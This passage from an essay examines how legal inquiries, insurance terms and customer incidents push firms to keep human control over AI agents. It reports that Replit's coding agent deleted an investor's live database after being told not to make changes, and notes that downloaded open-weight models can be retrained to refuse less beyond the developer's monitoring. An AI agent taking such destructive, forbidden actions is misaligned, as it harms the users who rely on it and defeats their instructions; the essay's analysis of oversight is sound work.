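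The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic that summer. CBS News reported in October that the agency had subpoenaed both companies and had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month, according to Axios, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. An investigation can therefore affect a developer before anyone has proved wrongdoing, because mounting a defense is expensive.

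Neither case shows that the law already makes developers pay for most of the harm they cause. A lawsuit may take years and end in a settlement, so a developer could still expect to bear too little of the loss for caution to be profitable.

Insurers have started to shift losses from AI onto the firms that use it. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy language for American insurers, introduced optional terms that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability coverage. A business whose insurer adopts these terms has to pay for such harm itself, which gives it a reason to supervise its agents more closely unless, as in Shavell's example, it has too little to lose. In that case, its victims may get no compensation.

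Other insurers sell separate cover for AI failures. A product that the startup Armilla launched through the Lloyd's of London market in 2025 can pay out if a chatbot becomes much less accurate than it was when the insurer first tested it. An insurer that tests systems could also charge less for an agent whose riskiest actions need approval. The customer would then save money by keeping the approval requirement, even if it had never had an accident. The Armilla product's terms don't show whether insurers offer such discounts.

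### What customers did

Some companies tightened control after an agent damaged their own business or a customer's. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted the investor Jason Lemkin's live database after he had told it not to make changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating test databases from live ones and said it was working on a mode that would let the agent plan but not change anything.

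Replit responded with separate databases rather than by requiring a person to approve each command. This protects a customer's data while the agent keeps working at full speed, so it reduces output much less than approvals would. Replit also had a strong commercial reason to act, because Lemkin had described the accident publicly and other customers could easily imagine losing their own data.

Amazon added human review after service outages. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had been involved in a 13-hour outage of a cloud service in China in December 2025. Amazon blamed an employee's overly broad permissions rather than the agent, but it introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems. In March, the newspaper reported that, after several outages at its online store, Amazon had told junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's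 approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon disputed how much AI had contributed to the store outages.

The break-even rule predicts this kind of tightening. Amazon loses sales when its store is down, so it bears a large share of the loss. It also sells Kiro to other companies, so it had more reason than most to say that the agent wasn't at fault. It still added reviewers, which suggests it thought the reviews were worth the engineers' time.

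The Replit and Amazon cases became public because the failures were embarrassing or expensive. They don't show that most firms add controls after a failure, because the evidence leaves out companies that loosened control and had no accident, and those that had an accident and changed nothing. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, human review became less common with no known accident or rival forcing the change.

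Surveys cover more ordinary cases, though mostly from the employees' side. Researchers at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for a 2025 study of trust in AI. About two-thirds of the employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without checking its accuracy, which suggests that control can weaken without any decision by the employer. The survey can't show whether employees check less at firms under more competitive pressure, as the argument about competition would predict.

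Customers can also pressure developers by switching to a less constrained model. A November 20, 2026 report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees describes a large shift toward Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. Its examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record. The report attributes the shift to low prices, easy customization and good performance, and does not say that the companies wanted weaker safeguards.

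A constraint could still have contributed indirectly, by making American models more expensive or harder to customize. The switch can also loosen control even if no customer wanted that. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how people use it and cut off accounts that misuse it. But a company that downloads a model can retrain it to refuse less, and the original developer cannot see or stop this.
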